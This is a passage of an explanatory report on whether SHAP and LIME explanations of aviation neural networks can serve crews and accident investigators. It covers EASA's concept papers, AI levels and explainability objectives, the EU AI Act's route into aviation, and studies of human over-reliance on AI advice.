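# Explaining neural-network decisions in aviation, and whether SHAP and LIME can support accident investigation

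## Neural networks in aircraft and the rules being written for them

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Aviation companies are developing networks that detect other aircraft in camera images, guide landings visually or steer aircraft along taxiways. A wrong output from some of these functions could contribute to an accident, so regulators want them to be explainable. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results. Pilots and controllers need that information during operation, and accident investigators need it afterwards. Engineers often use two methods, SHAP and LIME, which give each input a number for its contribution to one output. It is still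 very uncertain whether these numbers are good enough for an accident investigation.

A safety investigation is a state's official inquiry into an aircraft accident or serious incident under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Its purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

### How a neural network produces an output

A network takes in a list of numbers, its features, and returns one or more numbers. In a runway-overrun warning the features might be airspeed, tailwind, height over the runway threshold and the state of the runway, and the output might be a predicted stopping distance. Between the two lie layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to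 wₙ and constant b, the unit computes

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each layer's results become the next layer's inputs, and the last layer combines its inputs into the answer. Some networks replace the maximum with a different rule but work on the same principle.

The weights start as random numbers. Engineers then train the network on cases for which they know the right answer, such as recorded landings with measured stopping distances. For each batch of cases the training program measures the error E between the network's answers and the right ones, and works out by calculus how E would change if each weight moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

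w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Thousands or millions of repetitions leave a set of weights that gives good answers on the training cases. This is supervised learning. In unsupervised learning the examples carry no right answers and the program looks for structure in them, while in reinforcement learning a program practises in an environment and receives rewards or penalties for what it does.

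The networks closest to approval stop learning before they are installed in an aircraft. Bas Gouverneur, then chief executive of the Swiss company Daedalean, told the aviation journalist Alex Scerri that his engineers train the algorithm on one set of data, verify it on a separate set, lock it, and only then load it into the avionics. Any improvement comes later as an update. A locked network is deterministic, so the same input should always give the same output, which is important to anyone who wants to run it again after an accident.

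### Why the weights cannot be read as reasons

The manufacturer of a locked network can print out every weight, but the printout would be hard to interpret. A small network with 10 features and two layers of 100 units has 11,301 weights and constants, and networks that process images commonly have millions. The larger difficulty is that a single weight does not mean anything by itself.

Take one unit from an invented stopping-distance network, where t is the tailwind in knots and r is 1 on a wet runway and 0 on a dry one:

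h = max(0, t + 10r − 5)

Suppose the last layer adds 20 metres to the predicted distance for each unit of h. With a 4-knot tailwind on a dry runway, the sum is −1, so the unit outputs zero and the tailwind has no effect on the prediction. With the same tailwind on a wet runway, the sum is 9, so the unit adds 180 metres, and each further knot would add another 20. The tailwind's effect differs between the two landings even though its weight is 1 in both. A real network contains hundreds or thousands of such units feeding into each other, some raising the prediction and others lowering it, and the effect of any one feature depends on the values of the others.

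Nobody chooses a neural network's weights to represent particular things. Two training runs that start from different random numbers can produce networks that perform equally well with quite different weights. In an image network, the features are the brightness values of pixels, and usually no single weight corresponds to "wing" or "horizon". EASA uses the common term "black box" for this opacity, which makes learned models harder to verify than rule-based software.

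### How this breaks the tracing of software to requirements

Regulators require software to be developed more rigorously the more harm an error in it could do. They do not normally ask a manufacturer for the probability that software will fail, because software does not wear out and fails only if it already contains an error. The assurance levels run from A to E. The right-hand column below gives the number of objectives a developer must meet at each level under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

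| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft, with multiple deaths | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 26 |
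| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

Much of this work is tracing. As Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that they have met each one. For example, one requirement might be that the system warn the crew when the predicted stopping distance exceeds the runway remaining. Engineers break this down into detailed requirements, and a programmer writes code for each. A reviewer can then trace any line of code back to the requirement it implements or forward to the test that checks it. Tracing also reveals code that no requirement calls for. At the higher assurance levels, the developer must also measure how much of the code the tests exercise.

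A neural network passes this kind of check too easily. The code that runs it is short because it only multiplies, adds and compares with zero, and every line can be traced to a requirement. A handful of inputs will exercise nearly all of it. But the behaviour that matters depends on the weights, and no requirement specifies their values. EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors that it may not be possible to describe the behaviour of learned systems fully through the "flow-down of requirements" used in conventional development.

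The loss also affects investigations. When conventional software gives a wrong output, an investigator can, with the manufacturer's help, trace the output to a line of code and that line to a requirement, then establish whether the programmer or the requirement was at fault. With a neural network, the investigator can trace the output only as far as the weights. Explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME are attractive because they seem to offer a way to go further.

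EASA replaces the missing link with learning assurance, a set of planned actions meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. This shifts much of the scrutiny from code to data. The applicant has to show that the training data are correct and represent the conditions in which the function will operate, that the trained model also performs on data not used in training, and that it is robust in all foreseeable conditions. EASA accepts that applicants may be unable to open the black box far enough to meet every objective, in which case they must deal with the remaining risk by other means. It also warns that current technology may fall short of some of the agency's objectives.

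Out of caution, EASA will at first accept no supervised-learning application whose learned component includes items at assurance level A or B, or at the corresponding levels for air traffic software. For unsupervised learning, the highest level it will accept is D. In conventional design, an engineer can sometimes justify a lower level for an item if an independent item backs it up. EASA will not allow this inside learned components until it has more experience.

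### EASA's levels of AI

Assurance levels are based on the harm a failure could cause. EASA has a separate scale for how much authority a person hands to the machine. At Level 1, the human carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, but the human oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved. The examples in the table are illustrations, not official classifications.

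| AI level | Role of the system | Aircraft example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supplies information | A display marks another aircraft that a camera has picked up |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | Supports the choice of a decision or action | The system suggests the next radio frequency and the pilot selects it |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out assigned tasks towards the pilot's goal | The aircraft taxis itself along a cleared route while the crew watch |
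| 2B, collaboration | Works on a shared problem with the pilot | A virtual co-pilot and the captain work out a diversion together |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a human as safeguard | A cargo drone flies itself under a remote supervisor |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | A drone completes its flight with no one monitoring |

EASA's 2026 conference paper also lists a Level 0, for automated gathering and analysis of information that has no link to a decision. A low AI level does not guarantee a low assurance level, because a Level 1 function can still be dangerous if a crew relies on a false indication.

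The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the upper part of the scale. In a statement reported in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls for human operators to keep sole authority over decisions and warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also asks that the way these systems produce their outputs be transparent and open to scrutiny.

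### What has been approved by late 2026

As of early October 2026, no civil aviation authority is publicly known to have certified a machine-learned function for a safety-critical role. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, stated in October 2025 that no authority had yet done so, and no such certification has been announced since.

The leading candidate is Daedalean's traffic detection system. Cameras on the aircraft film the surrounding airspace, and a neural network detects possible collision hazards, from birds to helicopters, so that the pilot can avoid them. The system has two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. According to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025), which gives the supplier's view, the company was seeking approval of both at assurance level C, the highest EASA currently considers for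 a machine-learned item. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were reviewing them side by side. AIN's *AI and Sensors Set Boost Situational Awareness* (2025) adds that Daedalean had applied to EASA for a supplemental type certificate (approval to modify an existing aircraft type) covering small helicopters. The Brazilian operator Helisul was to be an early user.

The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the company expected approval by early 2025. Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, later spoke of a possible certificate early in 2026, and CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* still described this as possible in June 2026. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun alerting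 to be certified first and traffic detection second, both within twelve months. There is no public sign that either has been approved.

Destinus (2026), a defence company, announced in January that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and put Gouverneur in charge of its military programmes. It promised continued support for civil aviation. The announcement describes Daedalean's technologies as "certified" but doesn't name a certificate or an issuing authority, so it is weak evidence that the traffic detector has been approved.

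Other functions are in trials and worked examples. EASA has partially applied its guidance to a visual landing guidance system with Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system with Boeing. It has done the same for air-traffic tools that predict climb and descent rates or help space arriving aircraft. Its maintenance examples include software that checks X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images for damage. These exercises test the guidance and do not confer approval.

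Cockpit assistants are further from use. In September 2026, according to AVweb, EASA picked ten finalists from 50 submissions for a competition at its AI conference in Cologne. One was FOR-DEC AI, a system by Kairós Aeroespacial that helps a crew organise information and compare options. Kairós says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and that the crew can trace the software's reasoning, but this is the developer's own description. Commercial aviation already uses AI for less critical support work, and the new rules are meant to address the gap between that work and functions on which the safety of a flight depends.

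### The rules in Europe

EASA has no general AI rules in force yet. It handles applications through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs with novel features that the existing certification rules did not foresee. The special condition for learned systems is *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, dated 19 April 2022. EASA reported in its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023 that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, so a concept paper can affect a particular project even though it is not generally binding.

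EASA's current concept paper, Issue 02 of March 2024, covers AI Levels 1 and 2. EASA states that it is not definitive or detailed guidance. Its topics include explainability and the recording of data to support accident investigation. On 3 June 2026 EASA published a Proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under the present roadmap. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit logic and knowledge) and Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent.

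EASA is developing formal rules separately, under rulemaking task RMT.0742, according to its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. It is first writing a generic framework, based on Issue 02, and will then adapt it to individual fields of aviation. EASA published the generic part on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with guidance. EASA's consultation list shows that comments closed on 10 March 2026. According to AVweb, EASA had still not published its responses six months later.

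AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. It was not on EASA's list in late July, and AVweb still described it as forthcoming on 10 September. As of October 2026, applicants can therefore read a draft of the general requirements, but not of the rules that would apply them to aircraft certification or air traffic control.

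### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, applies across sectors and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. It affects aircraft equipment only indirectly, because under Article 2(2) most of its provisions do not apply directly to products that EU aviation law already covers. Instead, Article 108 amends the basic aviation safety regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139. It says that when the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act "shall be taken into account".

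Springlex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* reproduces the definition of a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Article 108 places the duty on the Commission as the author of aviation rules, so an avionics manufacturer will be subject to these requirements only as aviation rules set them out. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the section of the Act that contains them.

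The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended both the AI Act and the aviation safety regulation, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It made only a technical correction to the existing link between the two, and its larger effect was to delay the AI Act's high-risk requirements. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU product legislation, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Aviation has its own route through Article 108, so what will matter to an aircraft manufacturer is when the aviation rules themselves take effect, and nobody has set that date yet.

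### The United States and the joint industry standard

The FAA's Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance, published in 2024, is a plan of work and does not add certification requirements. In it, the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service, and favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. The FAA has since worked closely with its European counterpart. Besides the parallel review of Daedalean's system, it helped to develop NPA 2025-07 as a member of a group that included companies such as Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. In July 2026 Military & Aerospace Electronics still described both regulators as developing guidance, and the FAA is not known to have issued a certification rule specific to AI.

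Both regulators also need an industry standard for developing learned functions, much as DO-178C covers ordinary software. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE (groups G-34 and WG-114) is writing one, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In Issue 02, EASA listed the standard as in progress and expected to draw on it for accepted methods of showing compliance. The committee was on the programme of EASA's AI conference in August 2025 (EASA, 2025), but neither organisation is known to have published the finished standard since. Until they do, a company that wants to certify a learned function has to agree with the regulator on what evidence is enough for each project.

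## What "explainable" means, and what a crew can use in flight

EASA distinguishes explainability, a capability of the system, from an explanation, the information a person receives. That information must be understandable, reliable, relevant, appropriately detailed and appropriately timed.

In this invented case, an airliner has a hydraulic fault that weakens its brakes, and the crew must divert. A neural network ranks the airports within reach and recommends Brant, 60 nautical miles away, over Alder, 35 nautical miles away.

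| Condition | An explanation that meets it | An explanation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | "Alder: runway 300 m too short with weak brakes" | "Feature 14: −0.37" |
| Reliable | The runway message, when the network would have chosen Alder if its runway had been longer | The same message, when the network chose Brant because most crews in its training data went there |
| Relevant | The landing distance needed at each airport, which the crew can compare with their own calculation | The height of each airport above sea level, which is nearly the same and does not affect the choice |
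| Level of detail | One line for each airport, with more on request | Forty figures for each airport while the crew are working through an emergency checklist |
| Timing | Before the crew turn towards Brant | After the aircraft has passed the last point from which it could reach Alder |

Trials with pilots can show whether a message is clear, useful, short enough and early enough, but not whether it is reliable, because the same words appear in both columns of that row. If the runway at Alder really is too short, the message is true of the airport but can still be wrong about how the network reached its decision. A crew could not detect this error from the flight deck. Detecting it requires testing the explanation against the network itself, for a property researchers call faithfulness.

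### Interpretability, transparency, predictability and trust

Interpretability usually means that a person can follow the model's own working, though writers on AI often use the word interchangeably with explainability. A flowchart with six questions about runways and weather is interpretable. A network with thousands of units is not interpretable, but engineers can still compute explanations for it from outside.

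Transparency is how much of the system people can inspect. A printout of every weight would make a neural network transparent but would not explain any of its outputs.

EASA defines predictability as the degree to which someone can correctly forecast a system's state in quantitative terms. A pilot who has used an autothrottle for years can often predict what it will do without knowing how it calculates thrust. Conversely, a clear reason for one recommendation may not help a pilot predict the next one.

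Trust is a state of the user, and EASA regards explanations as one of several influences on it, along with the user's past experience, the maturity of the system and the predictability of its decisions. A good explanation can also lower trust, since a crew warned of a malfunction should rely on the system less. EASA distinguishes reliance, in which a person depends on a system but can still oversee it, from over-reliance, in which that dependence is excessive. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA warns of both over-trust and under-trust. To judge an explanation, designers therefore need to know whether users trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong, because the amount of trust alone is not enough.

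### Who needs an explanation

EASA identifies four groups:

- engineers and data scientists who develop the system;
- certification authorities who approve it;
- flight crews, air traffic controllers and others who use it in operation;
- maintenance staff, safety investigators and others who analyse afterwards what it did.

EASA then groups developers, authorities and investigators together, separate from operational users, because all three want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings. They need to find errors, biases and the limits of the model, and to establish causal relationships between its inputs and outputs. Operational users need help understanding the system's decisions, anticipating its behaviour and building trust in it.

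The word "causal" sets a high standard for post-operational explainability. In the diversion case, an investigator needs to know whether a longer runway at Alder would have changed this recommendation. It is not enough to know that short runways and recommendations to fly elsewhere tend to occur together.

One person can belong to more than one group. A maintenance engineer who uses a neural network to look for cracks in X-ray images is an operational user of that network. If the same engineer later examines data from a learned function on board an aircraft, they will need the more detailed kind of explanation.

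### Why one explanation cannot serve both crews and investigators

Suppose the crew accept the recommendation and the aircraft runs off the end of the runway at Brant. The message about Alder's short runway may still have suited the crew, who had a few minutes and a damaged aircraft and could check the figure.

An investigator would ask different questions. Which report of the runway's condition did the network use for Brant? Would it have recommended Brant if that report had been correct? Does it tend to recommend Brant in other circumstances, and could it mislead other crews in the same way? The message doesn't contain the answers, because its designers kept it short by leaving out nearly everything the network used. A full technical account would help the investigator, but the crew could not have used it.

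The message shown to the crew is still evidence because it helps explain why two pilots accepted the recommendation, even if it misstates why the network made it. An investigator therefore needs to know what the crew saw and, separately, what the network computed.

EASA allows applicants to explain a network's outputs to operational users with the same techniques they chose for engineers and investigators. Its examples for image networks include local approximation, the family of methods that includes LIME, and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an output. A designer could show the pilot only the input that contributed most to the output and keep the full list of contributions for later analysis. But if the method misrepresents the network, both explanations will contain the same error.

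### How the need changes with the level of AI

How much explanation a user needs in operation depends, according to EASA, on how authority is divided between person and machine.

| AI level | Explanation needed in operation |
|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | No more than existing cockpit-design rules require |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | Enough to support a decision that still needs human judgement |
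| 2A, cooperation | Enough to work with the system towards the user's goal |
| 2B, collaboration | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a shared goal |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Enough to override the system when necessary |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | None, because there is no user |

EASA's example of Level 1A is an enhanced display of visual traffic, which is what Daedalean's detector provides. That detector, the neural network closest to approval, may therefore need no special explanation for its pilots. EASA expects its guidance for engineers and investigators to apply at every level, including 3B. Investigators could still ask detailed questions about a camera-based detector after a collision, even if it shows the pilot only a marked aircraft.

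### What EASA asks designers to provide

Section C.4.1 of Concept Paper Issue 02 contains ten objectives for operational explainability, EXP-10 to EXP-19. The applicant first identifies what explanation the user needs for each output that matters to the user's task (EXP-10). The system must present explanations clearly and unambiguously (EXP-11).

EXP-12 deals with relevance. An explanation is relevant if the person who receives it can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that it might include:

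- the goal of the decision or action;
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training;
- the reasoning in the particular case, such as its steps or the weight of each factor;
- the circumstances that the system took into account;
- any trade-off, for example between operational needs, cost and risk;
- the sources of the data.

SHAP and LIME are designed to give the weight of each factor, so they could cover only part of this list. In the diversion case, a large number next to "runway condition" would not show the crew that the report was three hours old. EASA gives a similar example from a conventional cockpit, where two pilots need to know whether they are using the same source of weather information.

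The amount of detail in an explanation should depend on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system (EXP-13). EASA recognises that a long explanation takes effort to absorb and a very short one may confuse the user. Where the system offers a choice, users should be able to adjust the level of detail (EXP-14). A designer can also set a default or let the system adapt to the situation within fixed limits.

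EASA observes that people who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while those who distrust it may ask for more. This is probably true, but if trust determined the level of detail, a crew that trusted the system too much would get the least information for catching its mistakes.

Two objectives cover the timing of explanations. The applicant must define when explanations will be available (EXP-15), and users must be able to request an explanation or further details when they need them (EXP-16). If an action would affect the flight, the system should inform the crew first. In EASA's example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so because the extra drag will change the aircraft's performance. An explanation can also follow an action, to update the crew's understanding of the situation.

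EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, which should exclude the false runway message. EASA outlines how an applicant might comply on understandability, relevance, detail and timing, but not on validity. An applicant who wants to use SHAP or LIME therefore has to propose a test of validity and persuade the regulator that it is good enough.

The last two objectives concern the system's limits. User training must include procedures for handling warnings that the system has left its operational design domain or has low confidence in an output (EXP-18). Users must also learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19). An ordinary network returns a number for almost any input, including conditions absent from its training data, so a normal-looking output doesn't show a crew that the network is within its limits. Such a warning could be more useful than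 a list of reasons, and it takes less time to read.

### What the newer drafts change

The training company CAE told Halldale that the requirements in NPA 2025-07 are high-level and not tied to any particular technology. EASA told Halldale that operational explainability and human-centred design are meant to ensure that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely.

EASA's treatment of over-reliance is also changing. In Issue 02, EASA relied mainly on training to prevent it and on in-service monitoring to detect it. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation that invited comments on the NPA, Waller moved over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors and put interaction with AI under explainability. This should give cockpit designers more responsibility for preventing over-reliance, rather than leaving it to instructors.

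Proposed Issue 03 keeps the division between operational users and technical audiences, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post on the paper's opening chapters. The proposal also adds two forms of oversight for Level 3: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the monitoring. Explanations are harder to design for remote oversight because they have to inform someone who was not following the flight when the problem began.

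### A command that leaves no time for reasons

Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When it predicts a dangerously close approach, it issues a command called a resolution advisory. For example, the pilots hear "Climb, climb", and the vertical-speed display marks the rate they should fly.

According to the FAA's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), the system's logic assumes that the pilot will begin a 0.25 g manoeuvre within five seconds of a command. If TCAS II later strengthens or reverses the command, the assumed time falls to 2.5 seconds. Engineers wrote the rules that TCAS II follows, but a learned replacement would have to work within similar times.

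Two airliners approaching head-on, each at 450 knots, get 1.25 nautical miles closer in five seconds. Adults read about four words a second, so a pilot would spend all five seconds reading a 20-word explanation before touching the controls.

EASA states that a user in a time-critical situation neither needs nor benefits from a real-time explanation. Pilots instead have what it calls latent explainability, which is knowledge of the system from training that they can use to interpret its behaviour in flight.

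The argument for replacing explanation in flight with assurance and training is that engineers and regulators have more time and better tools than a crew, so they should decide before flight whether the aircraft's commands are good enough to follow. If they are, a pilot who stops to judge each command will probably make the outcome worse. Training then has to teach the pilot what each command means, how to fly it and why hesitation is dangerous.

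The collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 supports this argument. A controller told the crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 to descend. TCAS then commanded them to climb, but they continued to descend. The crew of a Boeing 757 were also descending, as their own TCAS had commanded, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The two TCAS units had coordinated their commands to move the aircraft apart, which would work only if both crews obeyed. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, later clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The Tupolev crew needed a clear rule about which instruction had priority, and an explanation of how TCAS had calculated the climb would not have given them that rule.

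The argument is weaker for a learned function, even in the same role. An instructor can describe the rules of TCAS II because people wrote them. Nobody writes such rules for a learned system, so an instructor may only be able to teach how it usually behaves, while a pilot would most want to know more about unusual encounters. The regulator would then need stronger evidence from testing, because neither the pilot's training nor a cockpit message could make up for a gap in that evidence.

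### When the system advises or shares the task

Assurance and training are less able to replace explanation when the crew have a decision to make. A Level 1B diversion assistant recommends an airport, but the captain remains responsible for the choice and can choose well only by comparing the recommendation with other information.

Suppose the tower at Alder has just reported that a longer runway has reopened. If the assistant displays the runway length it used, the crew can see that its information is out of date and reject the recommendation for that reason. Without that display, they have only the assistant's record. They may know from the certification evidence that 97% of its recommendations are sound, but this does not help them decide whether this one is.

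The crew may also know things the assistant cannot detect, such as a smell of smoke in the cabin. An explanation helps them see whether its answer takes such a fact into account. If they can only accept or reject the answer, their oversight is weak. EASA likewise warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

A crew that shares a task with an automated system needs a different kind of information. While an aircraft taxis itself along a cleared route, the crew need to know whether it is about to stop before an active runway. They could not learn this from a list of the pixels that influenced the steering. EASA advises that crews should generally receive information about short-term actions beforehand, and here a plain statement of the next action would be better than an attribution.

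These cases suggest that a crew's need for reasons depends on whether they have a choice and time to make it. They have neither with TCAS but usually have both with a diversion, although an emergency may leave them only a minute or two. That is enough time to check one or two facts, but probably not to study how a network weighed 20 features.

### What experiments have found

Experiments can show whether explanations help people make better decisions, but counting how often people agree with the system is not enough. Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are sound and 10 are unsound. Without explanations, crews accept 72 of the sound ones and 4 of the unsound ones. With explanations, they accept 86 and 7. Agreement rises from 76 to 93, and the crews may well report greater trust, but they also accept three more unsound recommendations.

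Two European projects under SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme, studied explanations with air traffic controllers. MAHALO gave controllers advice on keeping aircraft apart, and separately varied how closely the advice matched their own way of working and how much the display showed about the reasons for it. Separating the two is useful, since a controller may accept advice simply because it is what he or she would have done anyway. ARTIMATION compared three ways of presenting a proposed solution to a conflict between aircraft: the solution alone, with a heat map, or as a step-by-step story.

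The clearest results on wrong advice come from outside aviation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw how much each feature added to the price. Seeing this breakdown helped people predict the answers of a model with few features, but it made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

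This finding is relevant to SHAP and LIME because they also present a number for each feature. The apartment model was simple enough that its numbers explained its predictions exactly, so even a correct attribution can distract a person from noticing that the model's answer is wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They did not make the person and AI together more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

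Some designs reduce over-reliance on AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 participants to change the ingredients of meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants who had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who received a recommendation and an explanation straight away. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Designers who choose a cockpit display based on pilots' preferences could therefore pick one that makes errors harder to catch.

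These participants were not pilots, had no training on the systems and risked nothing by being wrong, so the size of the effects may differ in a cockpit. The direction of the effects is still a reason not to assume that explanations alone are a safeguard.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested a different approach with 32 professional pilots handling diversions. It compared a system that recommended airports with one that continuously helped pilots assess the situation. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system and, when combined with recommendations, also helped them decide faster. Pilots' comments suggested that designers should concentrate on helping crews gather information quickly. The results suggest that good information before a decision may help more than a justification after the system has made its recommendation, although they do not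 show that reasons are useless in the cockpit.

### The pilots' objection to black-box systems

The European Cockpit Association takes a stricter position than EASA. In its statement to Halldale, it calls black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if their "inputs, processing, and decision-making cannot be understood or tracked". It wants AI components to meet the same standards as other critical equipment, and says the label "AI" doesn't justify less control or understanding. It also warns that a system may reach the edge of its operational design domain and stop giving answers, or give made-up ones without alerting the user.

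Read literally, this objection would exclude most neural networks, including simple traffic detectors, whereas EASA is prepared to accept some opacity.

Pilots do not read the source code of conventional avionics, but they can rely on the manufacturer's engineers to trace a fault in it. With a neural network, there may be nobody who can do the same. The objection to neural networks is therefore stronger as a demand that somebody, rather than every pilot, should be able to understand each calculation.

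The association also asks that, after a failure, people be able to find out how a system produces its outputs. A cockpit explanation cannot meet that request on its own, because it contains only what the designers chose to display and is lost once it is no longer displayed, unless the aircraft records it.

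## What an accident investigator needs, and what must be recorded

An investigator often has to work with a wrecked aircraft, and sometimes without any surviving crew. Evidence about a learned function comes from the data the aircraft recorded, the tests the investigator runs on the network and the documents its developers kept.

In this invented case, a helicopter with a camera-based traffic detector collides with a white glider on a hazy afternoon. The helicopter's pilot survives and reports that the display showed no traffic. An investigator would ask seven questions about the detector.

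| Question | In the helicopter case | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| What did the network receive? | Whether the glider appeared in the camera images, and how large it was | This decision |
| What did it put out? | Whether the network missed the glider, or detected it and later software discarded the detection | This decision |
| Was it inside its operational design domain (ODD)? | Whether visibility was below the minimum for which the manufacturer had assured its performance | This decision |
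| Which input changed the output? | Whether the network would have detected the same glider without the haze | This decision |
| Would it do the same again? | Whether it often misses white gliders in haze | The network as a whole |
| What did the crew see? | Whether a marker appeared on the display, and for how long | This decision |
| Why did the design allow it? | Whether the training images included enough gliders in haze, and who decided that they did | Development |

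If dirt on the lens hid the glider, the investigator can look at how the operator inspected the camera and does not need to examine the network's weights. If the network detected the glider, the fault lies in later software or in the display. The evidence points to the network only if the image was usable and the network missed the glider.

To find out whether the network would do the same again, an investigator needs to check the reconstruction by testing whether the same images produce the same missed detection. Preventing another accident also requires knowing how the network performs on other gliders in other weather. A safety recommendation usually covers every aircraft with the same detector, so an explanation of one missed glider is most useful if it reveals a weakness that the other aircraft share.

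With conventional software, recorded inputs and outputs can be enough to explain a failure. When a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, its flight data recorder held readings from two airflow-angle sensors that differed by about 20 degrees, and repeated automatic commands to push the nose down. Boeing's engineers had written the software to use only one of the sensors, so investigators could connect the false reading to the commands. With a neural network, equally good recordings would not explain how the inputs led to the outputs, which is the only one of the seven questions that SHAP and LIME address.

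### The objectives for explanation and monitoring

In Concept Paper Issue 02, EASA sets nine objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, for explainability to technical audiences, including safety investigators. It expects to scale these objectives mainly according to how severe a failure could be. It also makes learning assurance a precondition, because it considers explanation impractical without confidence in the model's performance.

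The applicant lists everyone, other than end users, who will need explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles and expected expertise (EXP-01). This matters for investigators because an explanation written for a machine-learning engineer may be useless to an agency that has no such engineers.

For each group, the applicant then describes what explanation is needed (EXP-02). EASA expects this to serve at least three goals: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting remaining bias, and showing that the model has no unintended behaviours. However, EXP-02 refers to needs that support development and learning assurance, so an applicant could satisfy that wording without considering how someone would reconstruct a particular accident.

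Under EXP-03, the applicant should identify and document the explanation methods. Some methods explain the learned component as a whole, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate a unit. Others, such as local approximation and saliency maps, explain a single output. EASA's examples come from *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint EASA and Daedalean project. One aim of the project was to find gaps in learning assurance that explanation techniques might fill.

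EASA calls these methods illustrative and endorses none of them for accident investigation. EXP-03 also allows methods at the level of the component "and/or" the output, so an applicant whose stated needs concern only the whole network might provide no method for explaining an individual decision.

The next objectives concern information that the system produces while it runs:

- an indication of confidence in each output (EXP-04);
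- a check that inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution (EXP-05);
- a check that outputs are within the specified performance limits (EXP-06);
- a check that confidence is at the specified level (EXP-07);
- a record of the results of these three checks (EXP-08).

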